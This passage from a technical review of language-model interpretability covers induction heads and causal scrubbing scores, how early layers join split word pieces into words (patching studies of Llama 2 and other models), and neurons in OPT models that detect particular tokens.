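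For this model and these predictions, most of the information the induction heads use in their queries and keys comes from three tokens. Letting the four layer-0 heads attend to the whole text added only two more points. The single-token account was still wrong, partly because it omitted the two extra tokens and partly because it omitted most of the paths by which information from even the right tokens reaches the heads.

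### A local head in a circuit that is not local

Head 0.0 works almost locally, but the induction circuit it contributes to is not local. The attention score between two positions may depend on three tokens at each, but those positions can be hundreds of tokens apart. The induction head copies a token from the distant position, so no short window at the end of the text can determine its output.

The 79% also isn't a locality score for head 0.0 itself. The experiment replaces distant text with text from elsewhere, as a test of causal locality does, but it measures the loss instead of the head's activation, and it replaces the head's output only where the induction heads use it for their keys. Head 0.0 could write information about the wider context that these keys don't use, and the score would not change. A low score can also have a cause other than distant context, as the jump from 35% to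 62% shows.

Later work supports the idea that induction heads compare more than one token. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can give each earlier context a weight that grows exponentially with the number of tokens matching the current context. The matching tokens can have gaps between them. The growth is exponential because attention uses a softmax, so if each extra matching token adds 1 to an attention score, it multiplies the weight by about 2.7.

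*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* reports a similar effect in ordinary prose. An earlier token receives over twice as much attention when the two tokens before it match the current pair as when only one matches, and a third match increases attention again. These results are averages of attention weights, so unlike the swaps, they do not show which inputs produce the effect.

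### What a recovery percentage measures

The percentage can fall below zero if the replacements harm the predictions more than scrambling the induction heads does, and it can exceed 100% if they happen to improve the predictions. It also depends on the baseline. The single-token hypothesis leaves a loss of about 0.194, which would count as a 97% recovery if measured against a much worse model with a loss of 1.16.

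Averaging the loss can also hide errors. Suppose the replacements raise the loss by 0.5 on one token and lower it by 0.5 on another. The average does not change, so the hypothesis scores 100% even though it is wrong about both tokens. This can happen in practice with induction. In a passage that mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival, the intact model predicts "Folk" after the second "Newport". A version that is worse at induction has a lower loss on "Jazz", which offsets its higher loss on other tokens.

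*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) applied a stricter measure to the same model. It took the absolute change in loss at each token before averaging, so gains and losses could not cancel, and it scored all tokens instead of those that favour induction. On this measure, the single-token hypothesis explained 28% of the effect, even with head 0.0 allowed to read any earlier token. Adding the other layer-0 heads as routes raised the figure to 49%, and a three-token window raised it to 55%. The hypotheses ranked in the same order as before, but their scores were much lower. Since the tokens, the measure and some details of the swaps all changed, we cannot tell how much each contributed to the drop.

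Part of the remaining effect had nothing to do with induction. Head 1.5 also copies some tokens simply because they have appeared before, whatever the current token is, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call "parroting". The three-token hypothesis accounted for about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction tends to help, but only 46% on uncommon tokens that had already occurred in the text. When they let the head's keys carry the identity of the token it copies, the overall figure rose to 74%. Parroting had been less apparent in the original experiment because of the tokens selected for it.

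Even a high score shows only that the chosen inputs are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a vote among identical voters, where any majority settles the result, so a hypothesis that omits the minority still scores perfectly. Similarly, a component that reads distant text could pass a swap test if the nearby tokens nearly always outweigh the distant ones.

Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing also cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. A hypothesis can score too well if it leaves out a part of the model that works against the behaviour being studied.

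Buck Shlegeris, who worked on the method, later said its main contribution was negative results about interpretability. He thought the method showed that induction heads are not the simple circuit many had claimed, and that few researchers adopted it partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that explanations of toy models of modular arithmetic had held up quite well under such tests. For the previous-token head, the low scores led to a better account, but the evidence comes from only one two-layer model without MLPs.

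### Context cues in larger models

Some induction heads in larger models use context well outside a three-token window. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) built sequences that repeated the same tokens in several different orders, so the right continuation of a token depended on the tokens before it. In every model they tested, some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to continuations from the matching order, while others in earlier layers did not.

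Saanum and Schulz (2025) found something similar in *Not all induction heads are created equal* when they repeated a line of Shakespeare seven times and scrambled the third copy. Two induction heads in the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B almost stopped attending to the scrambled copy, although it contained the same tokens as the others.

One prompt mentions San Antonio and the Alamo, then San Francisco and its bridge, and ends "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". Head 19-3 (layer 19, head 3) of Qwen2.5-1.5B attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco". A few neighbouring tokens could explain both earlier results but not this one, because the last three words, "I liked San", contain no clue to the right city and "Alamo" is seven words back. Saanum and colleagues found the same preference for the right continuation across 32 prompts of this kind.

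They also examined head 13-4 of this model, which attends to the previous token at every position. When they set its output to zero, induction head 14-3 in the next layer still attended mainly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, but it almost completely stopped favoring the ones from the matching order. They infer that chains of previous-token heads, each moving information forward by one position, give the induction head more distant context.

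This is plausible, because by layer 13 the stream at t−1 may already contain information from many earlier tokens. But the ablation does not establish it. If head 13-4 passed on only the identity of the previous token, the induction head could still use that to match two tokens instead of one, and removing head 13-4 would have much the same effect.

Saanum and colleagues also found that a linear classifier could tell from the head's output, with over 90% accuracy, whether a run of tokens repeated the order of the run before it. But they averaged the output over each run, so the classifier had information from several positions. A more direct test would keep the token at t−1, replace the text before it, and check whether head 13-4's output at t still helps the induction head choose the right context.

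Newer methods try to trace the cause of an attention weight without a second text. Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* (2025), start from a head's score for one token, before the softmax, and subtract the average of its scores for the other tokens. They split this difference into contributions from directions in the head's query-key matrix, and then from the earlier components that wrote to those directions. They keep the smallest set of contributions that adds up to the total. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) refines the procedure and reports less noisy circuits, with signals that can often be described briefly in words.

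Such a trace could show whether a previous-token head's attention to t−1 in a given text depends on token embeddings or on the output of earlier heads. If it depends on an earlier head, researchers still have to find out which tokens that head attended to.

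## How early layers join word pieces into words

One basic use of a previous-token head's record is putting split words back together. Tokenizers often split rarer words at places that have nothing to do with meaning. The tokenizer of Meta's open Llama 2 models, for example, splits "northeastern" into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern". Detokenization is the process of building one representation of a word or phrase from several tokens. Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the finished representation cannot appear before the last piece.

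Most of the evidence suggests that attention heads in early layers copy information from a word's earlier pieces to its last piece, and MLPs then combine it with the last piece's embedding. If nothing else enters the computation, the result is a local function whose window is as long as the word.

### Signs that models assemble words

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, split words that have their own token, such as "cats", into pieces, such as "ca" and "ts", and fed the pieces to Llama 2 7B. They then compared the residual stream at the last piece with every vector in the model's input embedding table. At layer 15, the closest vector was the original word's in over 80% of cases. When they broke words up by adding typos instead, the closest vector was the correctly spelled word's about 40% of the time.

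A word that always takes several tokens has no vector in this table, so it needs a different test. Kaplan and colleagues inserted the vector from the word's last token into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases. For 23% of the words, no layer's vector worked.

To check whether these results only reflect which pieces often occur together, the researchers made nonwords by shuffling the pieces of 10,000 real words, keeping typical endings at the end. A simple classifier distinguished words from nonwords with 89% accuracy using the last piece's vector at layer 13. It reached only 61% using the next-to-last piece, although the pieces up to that point also tend to occur together. The difference thus seems to depend on the word being complete.

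In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found a possible side effect of this process. They trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to identify a token and its neighbours from the residual stream at that token's position. At most positions, the probes could still identify the current and previous tokens after the early layers, but at the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy fell sharply within the first few layers.

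Feucht and colleagues call this "erasure", but the information isn't necessarily gone. A linear probe finds information only in the form it was trained on. In an experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, Llama 2 could often write out every piece of a word from the last piece's vector. A safer conclusion is that early layers convert information about the separate tokens into another form.

Feucht and colleagues also tried to use erasure to list the multi-token units that a model treats as words. Their score for a sequence goes up if its own tokens become harder to identify between layers 1 and 9, and down if tokens outside it do. On 500 Wikipedia articles, this produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B, 45% of which were multi-token words or named entities. Although erasure is clear on average, it detected individual words poorly. The method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the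 articles, and for Llama 3 8B only 5% of the sequences were words or named entities.

Later layers use the vector at the last piece of a word. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) identified attention heads that copy whole words from earlier in the text and attend to the last piece of the word they copy. When they ablated these heads in Llama 2 7B, the model became worse at translating words and finding synonyms but could still copy random tokens. Ablating ordinary induction heads, which copy one token at a time, had the opposite effect.

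### Pairs of artificially split words

None of these results shows which early components join the pieces into words. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) use activation patching to look for them. Like Kaplan and colleagues, they split words that have a single token, so that the intact word provides a reference for what the model should compute. Their main experiments use Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and a pool of 8,933 words.

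Their measure of success, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the layer-30 residual streams at the last piece of the split word and at the intact word. It is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. Canonicity also predicts the model's behavior. In the 20% of splits with the highest canonicity, the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest 20%.

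How well the model joins the pieces of a word depends on where the word is split. After "ad|vanced", the model predicts much the same continuations as after "advanced". After "advance|d", its predictions include "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had started a new word, "draft" or "diet".

Busigin and Pinter used this variation to build thousands of pairs in which one split succeeds, the other fails, and the two share a token:

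- "po|or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err|or" (0.48) share the last token
- "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51) share the first token

"po|or" and "err|or" have the same embedding at the last position, so any later difference there must come through attention. In "fo|lder" and "fo|od", the heads copy from the same first token, so the difference must come mainly from what the model does with the last token.

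The researchers copied one activation at the last position from the successful run into the failed run. They then measured how far the failed run moved towards the successful word, so that a patched "err|or" counts as a success if it ends up resembling "poor". The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed),

where all three terms are similarities to the intact version of the successful word.

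### Attention carries a signal and the MLP combines it

In pairs that share the last token, patching the output of layer-1 attention raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. (Busigin and Pinter count from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer.) The successful splits reached 0.91, so the patch closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component at any layer. After the patch, the model's top prediction matched the one after the intact successful word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. Patching in an activation from an unrelated word gave 3.9%.

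In pairs that share the first token, the same patch closed only 1% of the gap. The layer-1 attention outputs of the two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.95, so there was little difference to transfer. Patching the layer-1 MLP output instead closed 53% of the gap.

This second 53% does not by itself show that the MLP combines the two tokens. Even if the MLP wrote the same vector for "lder" whatever came before it, copying that vector into the run on "fo|od" would push that run towards "folder". In the pairs that share the last token, that token's embedding was the same in both runs, but copying the MLP output at layer 2 still closed 28% of the gap, so the early MLPs' output depends on both tokens.

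Three of the 32 attention heads in layer 1 (heads 24, 27 and 28) carry most of the attention signal. Patching head 27 alone closed 17% of the gap, patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7%, and patching all three closed 39%. Nearly all of the effect came from the value vectors at the first piece. Patching the heads' queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing, so the heads treat "po|or" and "err|or" differently mainly in what they copy rather than where they attend.

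The three heads copy something far from a finished word. Their output has an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the embedding of the intact word, compared with −0.01 for the other heads. Even so, the size of the three heads' combined push towards that embedding predicts moderately well whether a split will succeed.

Previous-token heads also operate in ordinary text, so Busigin and Pinter checked whether layer-1 attention does anything special for split words. They paired two-word sequences that share the second word, such as "the cat" and "a cat", and applied the same patch. No single-token version of "the cat" exists, so they compared each patched run with the successful or source run instead. On this measure, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for two-word sequences and 50.8% for split words.

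The difference is large, but selection may account for part of it. The split-word pairs had to differ in canonicity by at least 0.30, and the researchers could not apply that filter to two-word sequences because canonicity is undefined for them. Many pairs like "the cat" and "a cat" probably also differ less in meaning than "poor" and "error" do.

### Longer words and relays

When a word has more than two pieces, information from the first piece has to move further to reach the last. To measure how many layers this takes, Busigin and Pinter compared splits that differ only in their first piece, such as "ant|ic|ipa|tion" and "part|ic|ipa|tion". They copied the whole residual stream at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time.

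In Llama 2 7B, the residual stream after layer 2 was enough to close 80% of the gap for two-piece words. For three-piece words it took until layer 5, but for six-piece words it took only one more layer. Distance mattered as well as length, since layer 3 was enough when the middle piece of a three-piece word differed instead of the first.

The positions between the first and last pieces relay information about the first piece. In five-piece words, the researchers took a successful run and replaced the stream at one middle piece, one layer at a time, with the stream from the failed run. The token at that position was the same in both runs, so the replacement could only do harm by changing information about the first piece that the position had already picked up. Each middle position mattered in a window of two or three layers, and the window was about one layer deeper for each successive position.

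The relays are partly redundant. Corrupting all the middle positions of a five-piece word together lowered canonicity by up to 21%, 1.6 times the sum of the effects of corrupting each position separately. But a drop of only 21% means that much of the information reaches the last piece another way, presumably through heads that attend directly to the first piece. An analysis of only the last two tokens would miss both routes.

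### Rotary and learned positions

Busigin and Pinter found the same order of steps in twelve models from eight families. In each, the last position first reads from the earlier piece, and MLPs then do the work that separates successful splits from failed ones. The depth varies with how the model represents position. In this table, each entry is the first layer after which the stream at the last piece closes at least 80% of the gap:

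| Position scheme | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| Distance penalty (ALiBi) | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned vectors | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

BLOOM-7B1 is the only model that uses ALiBi, which subtracts from each attention score a penalty that grows with distance. This gives a head less precise information about a token's distance than rotary embeddings can. Busigin and Pinter summarise the two-piece results as 1 to 5 layers for models with concentrated processing and 5 to 10 for models with learned positions.

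They checked the obvious alternative explanations, but the two groups overlap in size, width, training data, tokenizer and MLP type. For example, GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training corpus, but GPT-J, which uses rotary positions, reaches the threshold at layer 1, while GPT-Neo, which uses learned positions, reaches it at layer 5. However, the five models with learned positions come from only three families, and nobody has trained two models that differ only in their position scheme.

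Their proposed explanation, which they did not test, is that a head with rotary embeddings can find the previous position in one step, while models with learned positions first have to work out which position that is. This is consistent with head 4.11 in the smallest GPT-2 relying on earlier heads to find the previous token.

The arrangement of the layers could also shift the result slightly. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so an MLP can't use the output of layer-1 attention until the next layer. The three Pythia models reach the threshold at layer 3, one layer later than Llama 2 and Gemma 2, but these are too few models to prove the cause.

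### What GPT-2's weights show about its first layer

GPT-2's first layer shows signs of preparing for detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* examines the heads of the smallest GPT-2 without running the model on any text. It splits the attention scores into token and position terms. The token-comparison term measures how strongly a head favours a given earlier token for a given current token, regardless of their positions.

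For the current token "iens", head 7 gives its two highest scores, out of a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, to " sap" and "Al", which form "sapiens" and "Aliens". For " Jackson", its top three are " Peter", " Jesse" and " Michael".

To go beyond examples, the study compares these scores with how often each pair of tokens occurs in OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages:

1. Fix a current token and compute the head's score for every token in the vocabulary as a possible earlier token.
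2. Move a threshold down through the scores. At each level, record what share of the current token's bigram occurrences in the corpus has a first token above the threshold.
3. Summarise the resulting curve by the area under it (AUROC), which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one.
4. Average the result over all current tokens.

Head 7 scores 0.88, and the next two heads score 0.81 and 0.79. Three heads score 0.40 or less, which means they tend to give low attention scores to tokens that often come just before the current one. Head 1 is one of these because it mainly attends to copies of the current token.

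Another term of the score depends only on the earlier token. In head 7, this term favours rare tokens (its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68), which could help the head attend to "sap" more than to "the". Position terms add a preference for nearby tokens. Together, the terms lead the head to attend to tokens that are close, uncommon and likely to belong with the current one.

Matching bigram counts is not quite the same as assembling words, because many frequent pairs, such as "of the", don't form a word. Attention scores also can't show what later layers do with the copied information. A head that helps to assemble words should stop doing so when the current token is already a complete word, and the study acknowledges that its analysis doesn't explain how the model makes that switch.

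The patching results suggest that the first layer only begins to join word pieces. In GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL, copying the last piece's residual stream after layer 1 closed 2.3% of the gap, compared with 60.5% in Llama 2 7B. The weight analysis covered models of a different size, so these results don't contradict it. The patch also leaves the first piece unchanged, so heads in later layers can still bring in the wrong word's first piece. Still, the low figure makes it unlikely that these larger GPT-2 models finish moving information from the first piece to the last in their first two layers.

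### How much the surrounding text matters

The patching experiments cannot show whether detokenization is local. Each input consisted of a start token and the pieces of one word, so no wider context could have influenced the result.

Busigin and Pinter tested whether what they learned from isolated words carries over to sentences. They took the splits in the top and bottom fifths by canonicity and averaged each group's layer-2 residual streams at the last piece. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and projecting a new word's stream onto it gives a score for how likely the split is to succeed. On isolated words not used to find the direction, the score had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning a successful split outscored a failed one 94% of the time.

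Busigin and Pinter then placed split words in sentences from Wikipedia and recomputed canonicity. The direction fitted on isolated words still scored 0.91 on new words in these sentences. At the corresponding layers of the twelve models, moving from isolated words to sentences lowered the score by at most 0.04, with a median drop of 0.004. The direction became less accurate on sentences in deeper layers, and its score fell below 0.7 in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B. A direction fitted on words in sentences stayed accurate. Busigin and Pinter infer that the last piece has picked up little from the preceding sentence at layer 2 but takes in more context in deeper layers.

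This result gives some support to the local account, but it does not measure locality directly. The test covers only one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, so the rest of the residual stream could already depend heavily on the sentence. AUROC measures only how words rank, so it would not change if the context raised every word's score by the same amount. Leaving out the middle 60% of splits also makes the two groups easier to tell apart.

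Kaplan and colleagues normally gave the model the 100 tokens before each split word. When they left these tokens out, the results followed the same trend across layers, but the model recovered slightly fewer words. Most of the process therefore works from the pieces alone, though earlier text seems to help a little, perhaps by making some words easier to guess.

Attention between the pieces is also necessary. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on questions split into single characters. The original tokens often became readable in the residual stream. In Gemma 2 9B, up to 97% of them appeared among the five closest matches at some character position. When the researchers blocked attention between characters of the same original token in the first five layers, fewer tokens became readable.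 Blocking it from an early layer onwards also reduced the models' accuracy.

This confirms that nearby characters matter but does not show how much distant text adds. A more direct test would keep the pieces of a word, replace or remove everything before them, and measure the change in the full residual stream at the last piece.

### Lookup, AND neurons, hashing or gradual combination

Researchers disagree more about the second step, which is what the MLP computes once attention has brought the pieces together. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as a lookup, in which the MLPs contain an internal lexicon and retrieve the full word's representation when the right pieces arrive.

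Their main evidence comes from ablation. They split words such as "eating" into a root and a suffix, found the MLP outputs that most resembled the intact word, and removed them, which affected only about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect.

Part of this result is close to circular, because the researchers removed the outputs that resembled the word and then measured whether the residual stream resembled the word. Their second experiment avoids this problem by splitting country names into pieces and asking the model for the capital. Accuracy fell from 88% to 41% when they removed the outputs that matched the country's name, and to 74% when they removed random ones. The model's later computation therefore depends on the matching outputs. But an MLP could produce such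 an output without retrieving a stored item, so the experiment doesn't establish how the MLP computes it.

The simplest way to recognise a pair of tokens is with one neuron. Let m be 1 if the previous token is "Michael" and 0 otherwise, and let j be 1 if the current token is "Jordan" and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes max(0, m + j − 1) is active only if both tokens are present, so it computes a logical AND. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested a version of this idea in its Fact Finding series, which investigated how a model recalls the sport of athletes with two-token names. In that model, heads in layers 0 and 1 copy the first name to the surname's position, and the MLPs in layers 2 to 6 determine the sport.

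There are far more names than neurons, so on this hypothesis each neuron would have to recognise many athletes. This causes errors. Suppose a neuron adds up a contribution from each name and fires when the total exceeds a threshold θ. If it fires for both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, then

(michael + jordan) + (tim + duncan) > 2θ.

Rearranging the same four contributions gives

(michael + duncan) + (tim + jordan) > 2θ,

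so the neuron must also fire for Michael Duncan, Tim Jordan or both. The hypothesis is that each athlete activates a different set of neurons, so that their correct contributions add up and the errors mostly cancel.

Three predictions of this hypothesis failed. One was that the MLPs should not depend on one another if each neuron reads the names directly, but blocking the paths between them made the model clearly worse. Another was that a neuron that recognises the person should matter equally for everything the model can recall about him, but across nine facts about Michael Jordan, mostly different neurons mattered for different facts.

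The third test measured how much of a neuron's response requires both names together. With a for its average activation, the quantity is

a(Michael Jordan) − a(other Jordans) − a(other Michaels) + a(neither name).

This is zero if the neuron adds the effects of the two names, and positive if it computes an AND. In the median case, only about 23% of the combined effect on the sport came from ANDs computed by the neurons that directly influenced the answer. Those neurons got most of the combined effect from earlier MLPs.

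Google DeepMind's other hypothesis is that early MLPs turn each pair of names into a vector that has little in common with the vector for any other pair, even one that shares a name. The team calls this hashing. Later MLPs could then look up the athlete's sport without confusing Michael Jordan with Michael Duncan.

The early MLPs respond more strongly to known names than to made-up combinations, whereas pure hashing would treat every name alike. The sport also becomes gradually easier to read across the layers instead of appearing all at once. But the MLPs do break up the simple sum of the two names. On a scale from 0 (the sum is intact) to 1 (no trace of it remains), their outputs score 0.6 to 0.7, while MLPs with shuffled weights score 0.2 to 0.4. The team concluded that a mixture of hashing and lookup is possible but very hard to refute. These experiments also concern facts about people,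 and a model might need fewer steps to identify a word than to recall someone's sport.

Busigin and Pinter argue that the model combines word pieces gradually. When they multiplied the output of Llama 2's layer-1 MLP at the last piece by a factor α, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1 and then declined. Because they found no threshold, they concluded that the MLP does not retrieve discrete entries.

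The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because it changes the MLP's output after the MLP has computed it. Suppose the MLP did fetch a stored vector v for the word, and the rest of the residual stream were r. Scaling would give r + αv, which turns gradually towards v as α increases, so even a perfect lookup table would pass the test. If r and v are perpendicular and equally long, for example, the cosine similarity with v is 0.45 at α = 0.5, 0.71 at α = 1 and 0.89 at α = 2. Scaling the signal from the three attention heads would be more informative, because it would show whether the MLP's output changes gradually or switches at some point.

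The disagreement may also be narrower than it looks. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because several vectors can combine to form a word, and the model may retrieve the same word in more than one layer. A smooth response is evidence against a strict dictionary with one entry per word, but not clearly against this version. The single-step AND has the strongest evidence against it of the four accounts, at least for names. The experiments so far don't distinguish a soft lookup from a gradual combination.

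### Words that never have a single token

Busigin and Pinter's method requires an intact word to compare with, so it excludes every word that the tokenizer always splits. These are mostly rare words, technical terms and proper names, for which detokenization probably matters most. The experiments also cover only English.

Models could join the pieces of the excluded words differently. A model trained in the usual way practically never receives "table" as "ta|ble", because its tokenizer always produces the single token. It receives "northeastern" in the same four pieces every time, and could learn a more specialised way to join them. Models do become more tolerant of unusual splits during training. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) reports that in OLMo 2 7B, the differences such splits cause in the residual stream shrink during pretraining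 in all but the final layer, though they do not disappear.

Other evidence suggests that the two steps also apply to naturally split words. Kaplan and colleagues measured attention in 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia. In the first two or three layers of Llama 2 7B, the second token attended to the first much more than single-token words attended to the token before them. In later layers, the second token attended to the first less. The athletes in Google DeepMind's study also have two-token names, and attention brings those tokens together before the MLPs use them.

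Kaplan and colleagues also gave naturally split words new entries in the vocabulary of Llama 2 7B, derived from the vectors at the words' last pieces. They trained a small adjustment to these entries and left the rest of the model unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the model predicted the next token correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the original model and 47.3% when the new entries were averages of the pieces' embeddings. The vector at the last piece therefore contains much of what the model needs to treat the word as one unit, including information that the averaged embeddings lack.

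None of this shows whether layer 1, or the same three heads, joins the pieces of naturally split words. Canonicity can't be used to test this, and even for artificial splits it counts a split as a partial failure if the model's representation of the word differs from the intact token's but works just as well. A measure based on behaviour would avoid both problems. For example, the patching experiments could be repeated on naturally split words to check whether the model writes out the word when asked to repeat the patched vector.

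## Neurons that respond to particular tokens and n-grams

The word "detokenization" originally described single neurons. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) used it for neurons in the early layers of language models that Anthropic had trained with an unusual activation function. One of these neurons fires on "ing" at the end of "Trend|ing", so it seems to help turn two tokens into one word. Later studies searched other models for such neurons and used counts instead of inspecting examples. Most of this work dates from 2022 to 2024 and concerns older model families, so the counts may not hold for current ones.

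### Judging a neuron by its strongest activations

The activation function in Anthropic's models, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), makes the neurons in a layer compete with one another. It multiplies each neuron's input by that neuron's share of a softmax over the layer:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

The SoLU activation function leaves inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0 to four neurons almost unchanged, but shrinks inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 1 to 0.25 each. It therefore favours features that depend on one neuron over features spread across several. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress on early neurons in ordinary models, but they could easily interpret many early neurons in SoLU models.

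To measure the difference, members of the team judged 60 neurons from each of five SoLU models and 60 from each matching ordinary model, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent a minute or two reading about 20 snippets of text that activated it strongly. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of the SoLU neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones. In the largest pair, with 64 layers, 42% of the SoLU neurons and 33% of the ordinary ones were interpretable.

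A neuron can pass this test even if the rule is wrong. An evaluator who sees a neuron fire on "Trending" in twenty snippets doesn't learn whether it also fires weakly on "Blending", or whether it misses most other occurrences of "Trending". Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown evaluators examples where the neuron should fire but doesn't. In a note added after publication, they wrote that they had become more pessimistic about the measure. The strongest examples only test whether a neuron has a single meaning when it is highly active, and further experiments had made them doubt that they could infer much about its other activations from this.

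The SoLU models rescale each layer's activations before passing them on, which can make small values large again. In the paper, one researcher sorted about a thousand activations of a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. After the rescaling, the weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to "left" or "right". The check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that looking only at the strongest examples can miss much of what later layers receive from a neuron.

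### Two conditions for a token detector

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) counted neuron activations instead of judging examples. They studied models from Meta's open OPT family, ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Their sample of over 5 million tokens included Wikipedia articles, online discussions, mathematics problems and code. OPT uses the ReLU activation function, which outputs exactly zero for any negative input, so researchers can classify a neuron as on or off at each position without choosing a threshold.

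The test uses two quantities. Coverage is the share of a neuron's activations that fall on a given set of tokens. The hit rate of a token is the share of its occurrences on which the neuron fires. The procedure has three steps:

1. Keep the neurons for which one to five tokens have a coverage of at least 95%.
2. For each of these neurons, keep only the tokens with a hit rate of at least 95%.
3. Call the neuron a token detector if the remaining tokens still have a coverage of at least 95%.

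Voita and colleagues left the start-of-text token out of the counts because many neurons fire mostly on it.

An invented example shows why the test needs both quantities. Suppose " bank" occurs 1,000 times in the sample, and three neurons respond to it as follows:

| Neuron | Activations on " bank" | Activations on other tokens | Coverage of " bank" | Hit rate of " bank" | Token detector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
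| A | 200 | 0 | 100% | 20% | No |
| B | 1,000 | 9,000, over hundreds of tokens | 10% | 100% | No |
| C | 980 | 20 | 98% | 98% | Yes |

Neuron A fires only on " bank", but on just 200 of the token's 1,000 occurrences. A list of its activations would leave out the other 800 and make it look like a perfect detector. Something other than the current token must affect whether it fires, perhaps the previous token, if it fires only after " river", or the topic of the whole document. Repeating the test with two-token and three-token sequences would help tell these apart. If the neuron still fires on only some occurrences of the same longer sequence, it probably responds to wider context.

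Neuron B fails the test for a different reason. It might fire on every occurrence of several hundred financial terms and on nothing else, in which case the current token would completely determine its activation. The test finds neurons with a short list of triggers and misses local neurons with a long one, so Neuron B's failure is not evidence that it uses wider context.

Hit rates also matter for neurons in the last layers. Elhage and colleagues describe one that fires on "st" and raises the probability of "rag", which helps the model write "st|rag|glers". The neuron would implement a simple bigram rule if it fired on every "st", but its activation could depend on the whole passage if it fired only when earlier layers had already determined that the word was "stragglers". The examples that activate the neuron most strongly would look much the same in both cases.

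### What a pass shows about locality

The two conditions set a lower bound on R²(1), the fraction of an activation's variance that the current token explains. Suppose the activation is 1 when the neuron fires and 0 otherwise, and the neuron fires at a small fraction f of positions. Let c be the coverage and h the hit rate, which we assume is the same for each trigger token.

- On the trigger tokens, the variance that remains once we know the token is cf(1 − h).
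- On all other tokens, it is at most (1 − c)f.

These add up to at most f(1 − ch). The total variance is f(1 − f), which is close to f, so R²(1) is at least about ch. The value of ch is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, for a neuron that barely passes, and 0.20 for neuron A.

OPT, like GPT-2, runs attention before the MLP in each layer, so passing the test reflects something the model has learned, even in the first layer.

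But the test ignores how strongly a neuron fires. Suppose a neuron fires on every occurrence of a token that makes up 1% of the text, with an activation of 1 half the time and 10 the other half, depending on the topic. Its coverage and hit rate are both 100%, but the current token explains only 60% of the variance in its activation. This neuron would count as a token detector even though it passes information about the topic to later layers.

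A pass also establishes only statistical locality, meaning that nearby tokens predict the neuron's activation in the text tested. A neuron that needs both "elif" and a Python context would pass, because "elif" occurs almost only in Python code. This limitation matters little for a common word such as " bank", which occurs in varied contexts.

### Token detectors in OPT

The largest model in the study has 66 billion parameters and about 2.4 million MLP neurons, of which 5,351, or roughly one in 440, are token detectors. The tokens that trigger a detector are usually variants of the same word that differ in capitalisation, ending or leading space.

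Together, these detectors cover over 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of the vocabulary. No layer covers more than about 1,500 tokens, and most of the tokens that a layer covers have no detector in any lower layer. Voita and colleagues compare this to an ensemble, in which different layers cover different parts of the vocabulary. Larger models generally have more token detectors, and in models with at least 13 billion parameters, many of them are already in the first layer.

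The detectors are in the first half of the network, where many neurons never fired on the sampled text. In some layers of the largest model, over 70% of neurons stayed at zero on a larger sample of more than 20 million tokens. These neurons may be useless, or they may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. A phrase that occurs once in 100 million tokens has about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 5 million. For the same reason, a neuron that passes the test could have other triggers that the sample doesn't contain.

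A small design difference can change these results. The 350-million-parameter OPT model normalises the residual stream after each attention and MLP block, while the other OPT models normalise it before. That model has no dead neurons, and the number of tokens that trigger its neurons doesn't follow the pattern in the rest of the family.

### Bigrams and trigrams

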